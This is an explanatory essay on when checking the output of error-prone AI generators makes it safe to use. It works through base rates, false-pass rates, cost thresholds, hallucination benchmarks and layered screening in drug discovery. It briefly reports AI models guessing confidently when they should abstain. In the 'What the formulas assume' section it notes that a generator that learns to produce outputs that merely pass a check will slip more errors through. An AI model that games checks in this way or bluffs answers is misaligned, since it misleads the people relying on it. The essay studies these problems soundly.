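# When an unreliable AI generator is safe because its output is cheap to check

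## Generators, checks and base rates

AI systems propose molecules, proofs, bug reports and citations in large numbers, and many of the proposals are wrong. A wrong proposal does little harm if a test removes it before anyone relies on it, so the value of such a system depends on the test as well as the system. For example, a person looking for the factors of 8,051 can divide it by each prime in turn, and will succeed on the 23rd division, by 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Even random guesses would mislead nobody who did this check, because it exposes every wrong pair. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers, and record factorisations take enormous amounts of computing but can still be confirmed with one multiplication.

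Few tests are as reliable as checking a factorization by multiplying the factors. Laboratory assays give wrong results for some molecules, and reviewers miss some errors. A few quantities determine how much protection an imperfect test gives.

### Definitions and a worked example

The *generator* is the AI system or other process that proposes candidates, some good and some bad. A *check* is any test that a machine, laboratory or person applies to a proposal before anyone relies on it. The *base rate* (p) is the share of proposals that are good before any check. The *true-pass rate* (t) is the share of good proposals that the check accepts, and the *false-pass rate* (f) is the share of bad proposals that it accepts. A check by multiplication, done correctly, has t = 100% and f = 0. The *residual error rate* is the share of accepted proposals that are bad, which is what their users most need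 to know. The *check cost* (c) is the cost of checking one proposal, whoever bears it, and the *error cost* (L) is the loss that one bad proposal causes if it is accepted and used.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, of which 5% are correct, and the check passes 90% of the correct proposals and 2% of the incorrect ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
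| Accepted by the check | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Rejected by the check | 5 | 931 | 936 |

The check gives the right verdict on 976 of 1,000 proposals, yet 19 of the 64 it accepts are bad, a residual error rate of about 30%. It passes only 2% of the bad proposals, but there are 19 bad proposals for every good one, so bad proposals still make up a sizeable share of those it accepts. This error rate can't be seen from overall accuracy. Even a useless check that rejected everything would be right 95% of the time here.

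In general, the residual error rate is (1 − p)f / [pt + (1 − p)f]. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the check, the odds that a proposal is good are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A pass multiplies those odds by t/f, the check's *discriminating power*. Here t/f is 90/2 = 45, so the odds after a pass are 45 to 19.

The same check gives very different results with other generators. At a base rate of 50%, it would accept 450 good proposals and 10 bad ones, so about 2% of the accepted proposals would be wrong. At a base rate of 0.5%, about 82% would be wrong. How far to trust what a check accepts therefore depends on the generator's base rate as well as the check's accuracy. When bad proposals are common, lowering the false-pass rate also helps more than raising the true-pass rate. In the example, a perfect true-pass rate would reduce the residual error rate only from 30% to about 28%,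 while halving the false-pass rate would reduce it to about 17%.

The example treats f as fixed for a given check, but in practice it depends on the kind of bad proposals the check receives. A proofreader who catches every crude mistake may miss most of the subtle ones, so if a generator's mistakes become more plausible, the false-pass rate can rise even though the check hasn't changed.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

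In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many trials to solve and almost no time to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, can require visiting hundreds of websites, but a proposed answer is often quick to check against the question's conditions.

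Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Yang (2026) adds translation in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, since a person who wants to be sure a paragraph is correctly translated has to translate it themselves. A third group of Wei's examples is harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

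Wei also points out that people can create the gap by working in advance. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise, where reading the code line by line would be tedious. People have to prepare the key or tests only once and can then use them to check any number of proposals.

Wei draws a "verifier's law" from these examples: the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly claims that the new kind of software "easily automates what you can verify". Both claims are mainly about which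 abilities AI systems will acquire, which is a separate question from whether a particular output is safe to use. A user may have no answer key even if the model trained on millions of problems that had one. For that user, the checks during training have only raised the base rate of correct answers.

The Instagram example also shows that a check's false-pass rate depends on what the check is for. In a few minutes of use, a layperson can see whether photographs load and messages arrive, but not whether the site leaks passwords. The false-pass rate is therefore low for visible function and very high for security.

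### Why checking is not easier in general

Some people in AI alignment debates have objected to the broader claim that checking is easier than generating. Much of the claim's appeal comes from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most specialists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

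Outside that class, checking can be harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. The generator can choose an easy case, while the checker must handle any program it is given. Products of two primes are a smaller example. Anyone can produce one by multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051, but someone given only 8,051 has to factor it to confirm that it is a product of two primes.

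In software security, it is also easier to write safe code than to check that someone else's code is safe. A careful programmer can keep to simple constructions, but a reviewer of arbitrary code has to consider every input that an attacker might send. Many websites accept only simplified markup from their users because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary web code is harmless.

The objectors add that everyday experience is a biased sample. People mostly see work that buyers can judge, because that is the kind people outsource and sell. Checks also seem easy when people accept a high false-pass rate. For example, reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to find every error. Reviewing would be much harder if each missed error carried a severe penalty.

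A person who delegates work doesn't need to be able to judge every possible proposal. They can reject any that are hard to follow, or require evidence with them. For example, a claim about a number's factorization is easy to check if the factors are supplied, and a proof that a program stops can be checked even though no general method can decide whether every program stops. This policy rejects some good proposals, which lowers the true-pass rate, but it can keep the false-pass rate low. A specific claim of a flaw ("this input crashes the program") is also usually far easier to confirm than a claim that there are no flaws.

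People still disagree about how often a proposal looks clear but is wrong. Objectors note that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. Defenders answer that in some fields the errors show up later, for instance when someone runs the code and attacks it, and can be counted. Counting them seems the right way to settle the dispute, which then has to be answered separately for each field. The answer for coding is already contested. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that coding agents have reversed the old intuition, because they generate complex candidate solutions easily, while checking those solutions reliably is now the harder problem, since any automatic test is only a proxy for what people want.

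### How often current models guess

Checks matter more when generators err often, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason why language models err. The paper turns a model into a classifier of its own possible outputs, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. It then scores the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. The paper proves that the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the classifier's error rate on this mixture, minus two correction terms. One term is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

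On a half-and-half mixture, twice the rate of mistakes is (1 − t) + f. A model whose own judgement had t = 90% and f = 2% on that mixture would produce errors at least about 12% of the time. Birthdays are the standard example, since there is no pattern to learn and each person has 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

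If a model errs because it cannot tell true statements from false ones, asking it to check its own output helps little, so the check needs outside information, such as a register of births. Yang has a similar doubt about using one language model to verify another on tasks where checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding one.

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. When they asked one open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

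The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's original test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only when confident. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is not the share of all answers that are wrong, but the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals.

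In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Progress has been uneven. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more than Gemini 4 Argon.

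A model can get most questions right and still guess at many of the rest. On the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly, more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon gets 58% right and only about 4% or 5% wrong. Leaving partly correct answers aside, the base rate of correct answers among those given is about 87% for Fable 5.2 and 93% for Carbon. Both are far better generators than the one in the table. With that table's check, about 0.3% of the accepted Fable 5.2 answers would be wrong, compared with roughly one in eight without a check. The questions are hard by design, and error rates in everyday use with a search engine may well be lower.

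### Cheap per item, in total and for the checker

Yang calls verification cheap when it takes less effort than solving the problem, and gives the example of clicking a link to see whether a web address is real. The click confirms only that the page exists, so the user still has to read it to learn whether it supports the claim.

A check that takes little time per item can still take a long time in total. Yang imagines a model that has to extract one number from each of a million PDF files, where the tables have irregular names and formats. To verify an answer, a person has to open the file, find the table and read off the number. At one minute per file, that comes to nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Checking a random sample would take an afternoon and give a fair estimate of the base rate, but it would leave almost all the wrong numbers in place.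 Checking also takes more time per good proposal when good proposals are rare. At two minutes per check, the 1,000 proposals in the table take about 33 hours, or 44 minutes for each good proposal accepted. Automatic checks that run in parallel avoid much of this problem, which is why Wei lists speed and scale as separate properties.

How hard an output is to check also depends on who checks it. A bilingual editor can judge a translation with about as much work as translating it again, but a customer who ordered it because they can't read the original language can't judge it without paying more than they normally would. Wei cites Brandolini's law, which says that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. When one person runs the generator and sends the output to another, the sender saves time and the recipient has to do the checking. A recipient who can't do it has to either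 reject all the material, including the good proposals, or use it unchecked.

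## When one check pays, and when it keeps risk down

A person who can check a proposal can discard it, use it unchecked, or check it first. The best option depends on the error rates and on what good and bad proposals are worth. A check can be worth doing even if the checked output is less reliable than what people used before.

### The value of a checked proposal

Let V be the value of a good proposal that someone accepts and uses, and g the cost of generating one proposal. A checked proposal is good and passes with probability pt, which brings in V. It is bad and passes with probability (1 − p)f, which costs L. Rejected proposals bring in nothing. Generating and checking cost money every time, so the average net value is

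p·t·V − (1 − p)·f·L − c − g

Accepting every proposal unchecked is worth pV − (1 − p)L − g, and discarding every proposal is worth −g. Since g appears in all three expressions, it affects whether to run the generator but not what to do with a proposal that already exists.

Take the check from the earlier example, with t = 90% and f = 2%. Suppose a good proposal is worth $1,000, an accepted error costs $10,000, a check costs $50 and generation is free. The average value per proposal is then:

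| Base rate | Discard | Check | Accept unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | −$195 | −$9,450 |
| 50% | $0 | $300 | −$4,500 |
| 95% | $0 | $795 | $450 |
| 99% | $0 | $839 | $890 |

In the earlier example, with 1,000 proposals and a base rate of 5%, the 45 good proposals that pass bring in $45,000. The 19 bad ones that pass cost $190,000, and the checks cost another $50,000, so it would be better to discard every proposal than to use this generator with this check.

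Checking beats discarding every proposal when p is above (fL + c)/(tV + fL), which is about 23% here. It beats accepting every proposal when p is below [(1 − f)L − c]/[(1 − f)L + (1 − t)V], which is about 98.5%. Above that point, errors are too rare to justify spending $50 to check each proposal and rejecting a tenth of the good ones.

Citation checking has a similar upper limit. AI systems that look for fabricated references also flag some genuine ones, and when nearly every reference in a list is genuine, most of the flagged ones may be too. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for these systems, concludes that they are worth using only where bad references are common or where a person reviews the flagged entries. The AI systems also cost about a hundred times as much per reference as simple rule-based tools.

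Doctors face the same three options when they decide whether to withhold treatment, test first or treat without a test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the same two thresholds in medical terms. They trace the thresholds to Pauker and Kassirer (1980) and the net-value formula to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to value tornado forecasts.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied the thresholds to feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso, where a rapid malaria test cost €0.71. Among children under five in the rainy season, malaria caused 63% of fevers. They calculated that a test for this group would be worth using only below €0.44, so nurses should treat these children without testing. Among older patients in the same season, malaria caused 25% of fevers. If only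 deaths are counted, the test is worthwhile when the probability of malaria is between 3% and 61%, so nurses should use it for these patients. If costs are counted too, the test is worth at most €0.64, and the best choice is neither to test nor to give the standard drug. This last result depends heavily on the value put on preventing a death, which was at most €3,150. A much higher value would make the costs negligible and favour testing.

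AI models often misjudge whether a check is worth paying for. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models faced 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test one of two collaborators before relying on them. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 scenarios, including 17 where neither test would have reduced later costs even if it were free. The models chose wrongly at this first stage 28.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% and 4.2% at the two later stages.

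### Why costly errors need a low false-pass rate

If an accepted error costs $1,000,000 instead of $10,000, the same check beats discarding only when the base rate is above about 96%. Making the check cheaper barely lowers that threshold. The table gives the lowest base rate at which checking beats discarding, with t = 90% and V = $1,000.

| Check | L = $10,000 | L = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| f = 2%, c = $50 | 22.7% | 95.9% |
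| f = 2%, free | 18.2% | 95.7% |
| f = 0.2%, c = $50 | 7.6% | 70.7% |
| f = 0.02%, c = $50 | 5.8% | 22.7% |
| f = 0, c = $50 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The loss from an error, L, enters the formula only through the product fL, where f is the false-pass rate. If the loss is a hundred times larger, the false-pass rate must be a hundred times lower to keep the threshold the same. When f = 0, L drops out, and checking beats discarding above about 5.6%, however large the loss. This is why someone can safely test wild guesses at the factors of a number, even if a bank's security depends on the answer.

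When errors are expensive, a low check cost can't make up for a high false-pass rate. With L = $1,000,000, a $500 check with f = 0.02% pays when the base rate is at least about 64%, while a free check with f = 2% needs a base rate of almost 96%. Low cost matters more when f is already close to zero, because the threshold is then roughly c/(tV) and a cheaper check lets people use generators that are right less often.

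Many checks can be made stricter, but they then reject more good proposals. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a rule for how strict to be, in a model where several AI agents vote on each proposal. The rule multiplies the odds that a proposal is bad by the ratio of the two error costs, which in the notation used here is [(1 − p)/p]·(L/V). At a base rate of 20% and with L = $10,000, this comes to 4 × 10 = 40, so lowering f by one percentage point is worth as much as raising t by 40 points. If a stricter setting of the $50 check lowers t from 90% to 60% and f from 2% to 0.2%, the average result at that base rate improves from a loss of $30 to a gain of $54. At a base rate of 50% the factor is only 10, and the lenient setting is better, with an average gain of $300 compared with $240 for the stricter one.

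Adding more checkers of the same kind helps only up to a point. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) models a group of AI critics that share a blind spot, a share of errors that none of them can detect. If the blind spot covers 5% of errors and each critic independently catches 80% of the rest, one critic misses 24% of all errors, two miss 8.8% and three miss 5.8%. Adding more such critics can't bring the figure below 5%. That takes something different in kind, such as new evidence, a formal proof or a human expert.

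A very low false-pass rate is also hard to confirm. For 95% confidence that f is below 0.02%, the check would have to reject every one of about 15,000 proposals known to be bad. Those proposals would have to resemble the errors the generator makes in practice.

### Matching an existing error rate

People often want assurance that AI output will be no less reliable than what they use now. This "no added risk" condition is separate from whether the check pays. If a share e of the existing material is wrong, its odds of being right are (1 − e)/e. Since a pass multiplies a proposal's odds by t/f, matching the existing material requires

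t/f ≥ [(1 − p)/p]·[(1 − e)/e]

If half of all proposals are good and 1% of the existing material is wrong, the check needs a discriminating power of 99. If only 1% of proposals are good, it needs 99 × 99 = 9,801. A check that passes 90% of good proposals would then have to pass fewer than one in 10,000 bad ones.

The check in the running example has a discriminating power of 45. It starts to pay at a base rate of 23%, where about 7% of what it accepts is wrong, but it doesn't match the 1% error rate of the user's earlier material until the base rate reaches about 69%. Between those base rates, the user gains on average but relies on less accurate material than before. A check can also lose money without adding errors. At a base rate of 5%, a $50 check that accepts 90% of good proposals and no bad ones loses an average of $5 per proposal.

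Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive the same condition for AI systems that search for new knowledge. In their model, p is the share of candidates that are both valid and new, and it falls as the system uses up the easy discoveries. As p falls, a growing share of the new items that a fixed check accepts are wrong, which they call the contamination trap. With the example check, about 17% of newly accepted items are wrong when p is 10%, 69% when it is 1%, and 96% when it is 0.1%. To keep the error rate steady, the false-pass rate has to fall about as fast as the supply of new discoveries, unless the generator also produces fewer bad candidates.

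Errors can increase even when the error rate stays the same. The number of bad proposals accepted is N(1 − p)f, where N is the number of proposals, so it grows in proportion to N. Suppose an office uses 1,000 reports a year, of which 1% are wrong, and an AI system raises the number to 50,000 at the same error rate. The number of wrong reports rises from 10 to 500. Keeping it at 10 would require an error rate of 0.02%. If the AI reports replace the old ones, matching the old error rate is enough to keep errors from increasing. If they add to the old ones, whether 500 errors are acceptable depends on how much the roughly 48,500 extra good reports are worth, and to whom.

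Some checkers correct errors as well as reject bad proposals, which changes when checking pays. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads entries from financial documents, which a person may then review. If the software is right with probability q, and a share r of entries is still wrong after review, review pays when q < 1 − r − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. For example, if a review costs $1, an error costs $100 and 1% of entries are still wrong after review, review pays when the software is right less than 98% of the time. A larger error cost raises this limit, but never above 99%, because beyond that the reviewed entries contain more errors than the unreviewed ones. The rule treats r as fixed, although a reviewer who receives mostly correct entries might leave fewer wrong.

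### A cheap check before an expensive one

Checking an output can cost much more than generating it. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that adding a single AI verifier to one output multiplied the monetary cost by up to 53 and the delay by up to 29. One way to save money is to run a cheap check first and use the expensive one only for doubtful cases. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out which cases those are.

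In their model, the cheap check gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1, and the expensive check gives a verdict that everyone treats as correct. They prove that if w is the true probability that the answer is right, a policy with two thresholds is optimal: reject answers with low scores, accept those with high scores and send the rest to the expensive check.

The proof compares the average cost of each action at every score. With the earlier dollar figures and a $50 expensive check that never errs, accepting an answer on its score w alone costs (1 − w) × $10,000, and rejecting it costs w × $1,000 in lost value. Rejecting is cheapest below a score of 5%, accepting is cheapest above 99.5%, and the expensive check is cheapest in between. Accepting gets cheaper and rejecting gets more expensive as the score rises, so the three regions always come in this order. If the expensive check cost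 more than about $909, it would never be the best choice. Raising the error cost to $1,000,000 moves the upper threshold to 99.995% but leaves the lower one at 5%, so higher stakes increase checking without increasing rejection.

The check is most useful when its scores are both *calibrated* and *sharp*. Calibrated scores match how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Scores are sharp if most of them are close to 0 or 1. A check that gave every answer the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also has to hold for whatever the user accepts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that well-calibrated scores for single pieces of text don't guarantee a well-calibrated score for a whole document.

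Real scores are often poorly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't need calibration. The operator sets one target for the false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) and another for the share of right answers rejected. The algorithm adjusts its two thresholds whenever the expensive check shows whether an answer was right. It also sends a small random sample of the high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the expensive check. Without that sample, the cheap check could keep confidently accepting wrong answers without anyone noticing.

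They prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin, whatever questions arrive. The margin shrinks slowly. If the algorithm samples 10% of the confident cases and moves its thresholds in steps of 0.05, the margin at 95% confidence is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and still about 3 points after 100,000. The guarantee is far too loose to establish a false-pass rate of 0.02%, although the error rates in the experiments were much closer to their targets than the guarantee requires.

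In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. Another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored each move, and a program that knew the solution served as the expensive check.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
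| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm kept nearly all the benefit of full checking with 46% fewer expensive checks. The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, where the algorithm solved 60% with 2 expensive checks per problem and full checking solved 63.5% with 2.8. The cheap check was much less decisive on these problems. Its scores, which range from 0 to 1, were on average 0.36 from the midpoint, compared with 0.47 on easy problems.

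The models are old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. In both tasks, the expensive check also used the correct answers, which most users lack. The experiments do support the link between sharpness and savings. A cheap check saves least on hard problems, where people would most like to avoid expensive checks.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, tested the algorithm with much smaller models as the cheap check. It missed its 20% target for wrong answers accepted on all four datasets, with actual rates from 26% to 84%. On MATH, the small models gave even wrong answers average scores of about 0.83. The theorem allows a wide margin on streams this short (at most a few thousand answers), so these misses don't contradict it. Their own method chooses between two cheap checks and also considers how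 much the generator's several answers to a question agree. It met the target on every dataset, with rates from 14% to 20%. Because it changed several things at once, the results don't show how much the second check contributed.

These targets also limit the false-pass rate, not the residual error rate. With both targets met at exactly 15%, about 1.5% of accepted answers are wrong when the base rate is 92%, as on the easier MATH problems, but 77% are wrong when it is 5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) draws the same distinction for systems that act on confident answers and send the others to a person. It proposes using a threshold only if past cases give a 95% probability that accuracy among accepted answers exceeds the target. For a 99% target, that takes at least 298 accepted cases with no errors.

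### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that reviewers check every proposal. If they approve 5% of proposals without checking them, the false-pass rate in the running example rises from 2% to 6.9%, and discriminating power falls from 45 to about 13. Checking then beats discarding only when the base rate is above 46%, twice the original threshold.

They also assume that the check does no harm. An invasive medical test can injure a patient, and running an unknown program to test it can damage a computer. Böttcher and Felder add the average harm to the cost of the test. If each check in the example did $100 of harm on average, the lower threshold would rise from 23% to 32%.

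The formulas also use a fixed false-pass rate, but if a generator has learned to produce outputs that pass, or has searched for them, the check will miss a larger share of its errors.

Losses also have to be bounded, and small enough that the average loss is a sensible guide. With any fixed false-pass rate above zero, the base rate needed for checking to pay approaches 100% as L grows, so if the possible loss has no limit, no false-pass rate above zero is low enough. The average can also mislead when the loss is limited but very large. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but the first could bankrupt a company that can easily absorb the second.

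Finally, the person who decides whether to check must also bear the loss from an error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI makes work cheaper to automate much faster than it makes the results cheaper to verify, which rewards companies for deploying unverified output while hidden risks build up. The argument is theoretical, but the formulas illustrate the incentive. If the decision-maker in the example bore only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss, they would do best to accept everything unchecked above a base rate of about 86%, even though checking is better up to 98.5% when everyone's losses are counted.

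## Models of long pipelines and repeated search

Drug companies screen molecules in the laboratory, test the survivors in cells and animals, and then run trials in people, dropping most candidates along the way. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models this process to explain why drug research became less productive as its tools improved. In the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year, and automated screening later cut the cost of testing them about tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. AI systems that propose molecules increase the supply of candidates again, so it matters why the earlier increases didn't help more.

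### How the odds change along a pipeline

The model starts with A candidates that regulators would approve if a company developed them fully, and U candidates that they would reject. Each stage multiplies the odds A/U by its discriminating power. After the discovery, preclinical and clinical stages, the odds are

(A/U) × (t₁/f₁) × (t₂/f₂) × (t₃/f₃)

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is good, and each stage passes 90% of good candidates and 2% of bad ones. Each stage then multiplies the odds that a surviving candidate is good by 45. Three stages multiply those odds by about 91,000, so about 48% of the survivors are good. If one of the three stages passed good and bad candidates equally often, only about 2% of the survivors would be good.

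The rates in this formula have to describe how well each stage predicts final approval. Companies rarely see this directly, because they usually judge a stage by how well it predicts the next one. If a cell assay predicts results in mice, it will look successful even if results in mice are a poor guide to results in people. More candidates will then pass the mouse tests, but the ones that reach the clinic will be no better.

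### Predictive validity and throughput

Scannell and Bosley call a screen's ability to rank candidates correctly its *predictive validity*. They measure it as the correlation, ρ, between candidates' scores on the screen and their results on a later, more definitive test. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which only means that repeated measurements agree, so a reliable screen can still give the same wrong ranking every time.

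In their basic model, each candidate has two scores, one for the screen and one for the true outcome. The scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. A candidate passes if its screen score is above one threshold, and it is good if its true outcome is above another. The outcome threshold sets the base rate of good candidates. The screen threshold sets the throughput, since a company that accepts only the top 1 in 10,000 has to screen 10,000 candidates for each one it accepts.

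When the correlation is weak, even an extreme screen score predicts the true outcome poorly. If ρ is 0.5, a candidate that scores four standard deviations above average on the screen has an expected true outcome only two standard deviations above average. Screening more candidates finds higher scores, but much of the increase is due to error.

Scannell and Bosley found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as raising throughput tenfold or even a hundredfold. The model gives these results for the share of accepted candidates that are good:

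| Starting point | Share good at the start | With more throughput | With ρ higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 good, ρ = 0.5, top 1 in 10,000 accepted | 0.4% | 1.0% (tenfold) | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 good, ρ = 0.1, top 1 in 100 accepted | 1.9% | 2.6% (hundredfold) | 3.4% |
| 1 in 100 good, ρ = 0.5, top 1 in 100 accepted | 13% | 23% (tenfold) | 19% |

The last row shows that better correlation doesn't always help more than higher throughput. Extra throughput helps more when the screen is already fairly good, so it makes sense to improve a poor screen before speeding it up.

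People who work in drug discovery would notice a tenfold change in throughput, but experimental noise could easily hide a change of 0.1 in correlation. A company could therefore buy a faster but slightly less valid screen and end up with worse candidates. Scannell and Bosley suspect that this happened across the industry. In their account, the best screens led to good treatments, which made further work on those diseases less attractive and left researchers with the diseases whose screens predict poorly. The model shows that a small fall in validity could have cancelled large gains in speed, but this history is a hypothesis because nobody has measured most of the correlations involved.

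### Scoring molecules before making them

A predictive model can also serve as a cheap check before laboratory work. *DrugGym* (Retchin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates the stage in which chemists turn weakly active molecules into promising leads, using a protein involved in some leukaemias as the target. In each round, the program designs variants of the best molecules so far, scores them with a predictive model, and simulates making and testing the best-scoring ones. A campaign succeeds if it finds a molecule with suitable potency, solubility and affinity for fat before its budget runs out.

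Among campaigns that could make 200 molecules, 7% succeeded without scoring, and 73% succeeded when the program scored 20 molecules for each one it made. These runs assumed that the scoring errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.0. One unit on the potency scale is a factor of ten, so a typical score was wrong by several-fold, but scoring still helped a great deal.

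Making the scores more accurate helped much more. With a budget of 100 molecules, 51% of campaigns succeeded when σ was 0.5, but only 1% when it was 2.0. If making and testing a molecule costs $3,000, each score is worth about $1,655 at the lower error level and $114 at the higher one. A company should therefore be willing to pay over ten times as much per score for the more accurate model.

Scoring errors are safe in the simulation because the program still tests molecules with a simulated assay that has no added error. A wrong score wastes money but can't produce a false success. Real assays have errors, however, and the simulated one takes its "true" potencies from a docking program, which only estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. The simulated scoring errors are also unbiased, whereas a real model might consistently overrate one family of molecules, leading the program to keep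 choosing from it. The success rates are therefore better evidence of how much accurate scoring helps than of how often a real campaign would succeed.

### Combining checks

Suppose two checks each pass 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, so each has a discriminating power of 9. If their errors are independent, 81% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones pass both, and the combined power is 81. If both checks always give the same verdict, the combined power is still 9. The table assumes that 10% of proposals are good at the start.

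| How the second check behaves | Good passing both | Bad passing both | Combined power | Accepted proposals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the first | 81% | 1% | 81 | 10% |
| Catches half the bad proposals that fool the first | 81% | 5% | 16 | 36% |
| Always agrees with the first | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Misses the same bad proposals, but rejects good ones independently | 81% | 10% | 8.1 | 53% |

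In the last case, the second check makes the accepted proposals slightly less reliable, because it removes good proposals and none of the remaining bad ones. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a screen can likewise lower the share of good candidates among those accepted if its scores correlate strongly with the earlier screen's but only weakly with the true outcome. Two assays that agree may both be responding to the same irrelevant property.

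The false-pass rate that matters for a second check is therefore its rate on bad proposals that have already passed the first. Testing the two checks separately on a fresh set of errors would give 10% for both in every row of the table. Telling the rows apart requires collecting errors that passed the first check and measuring how many the second catches. An orthogonal check, which works on a different principle from the first, is likely to catch more of them.

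*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the multiplication rule for any number of checks whose errors are independent among good proposals and among bad ones. Because the powers multiply, five such checks with a power of 9 each exceed the 9,801 needed for a 1% error rate when only 1% of proposals are good. Together, they would also reject about 41% of the good proposals.

Shared errors limit this gain. Suppose 5% of bad proposals pass every check, and the checks err independently on all other proposals, with the same overall error rates as before. One check has a power of 9, and two have a power of about 15. The power falls to about 14.5 with three checks and to 7 with ten, which is worse than using only one. It falls because each extra check keeps rejecting good proposals when almost no detectable bad ones remain.

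Majority votes don't have this problem with good proposals, but shared errors can still make them wrong. Aksu shows that a shared cause of error sets a lower limit on a large committee's error rate only if it can make the members worse than chance. Suppose a misleading source affects 5% of yes-or-no questions. A large enough committee will still get nearly all of those questions right if each member is right 60% of the time on them, but if each is right only 40% of the time, it will get nearly all of them wrong, and its overall error rate can't fall below about 5%.

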